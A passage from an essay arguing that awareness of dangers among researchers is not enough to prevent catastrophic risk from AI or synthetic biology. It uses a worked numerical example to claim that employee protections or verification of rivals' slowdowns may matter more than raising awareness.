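Somebody has to be aware of a danger, but most researchers do not need to be if they follow good rules. A company whose engineers have never heard of existential risk might still test its models carefully because its lawyers fear being sued, the motive Sacks attributed to AI companies.

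The claim that awareness is sufficient is much harder to defend. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company is clearly aware of the risk and is still building more powerful models. Its leaders may be right that building them lowers the risk, but anyone who thinks they are wrong cannot attribute the mistake to a lack of awareness.

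Awareness can still be valuable if other conditions are in place. Suppose that of 100 researchers well placed to notice a danger, 40 are aware of it, 20 take it seriously, 5 speak up, and 1 changes what happens. If 80 were aware and the other proportions stayed the same, two would change what happens. Protecting employees well enough that half of those who take the danger seriously speak up, rather than a quarter, would also raise the number to two. Doing both would raise it to four.

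The best use of money therefore depends on which obstacle is cheapest to reduce in a particular field. A conversation with an immunologist may be enough for synthetic biologists who have never considered how an immune system would respond to their organism. Another talk about extinction would add little at a frontier AI company where staff already discuss catastrophe among themselves. Legal protection for employees who report dangers, or a reliable way to check whether rivals have slowed down, would probably do more there.
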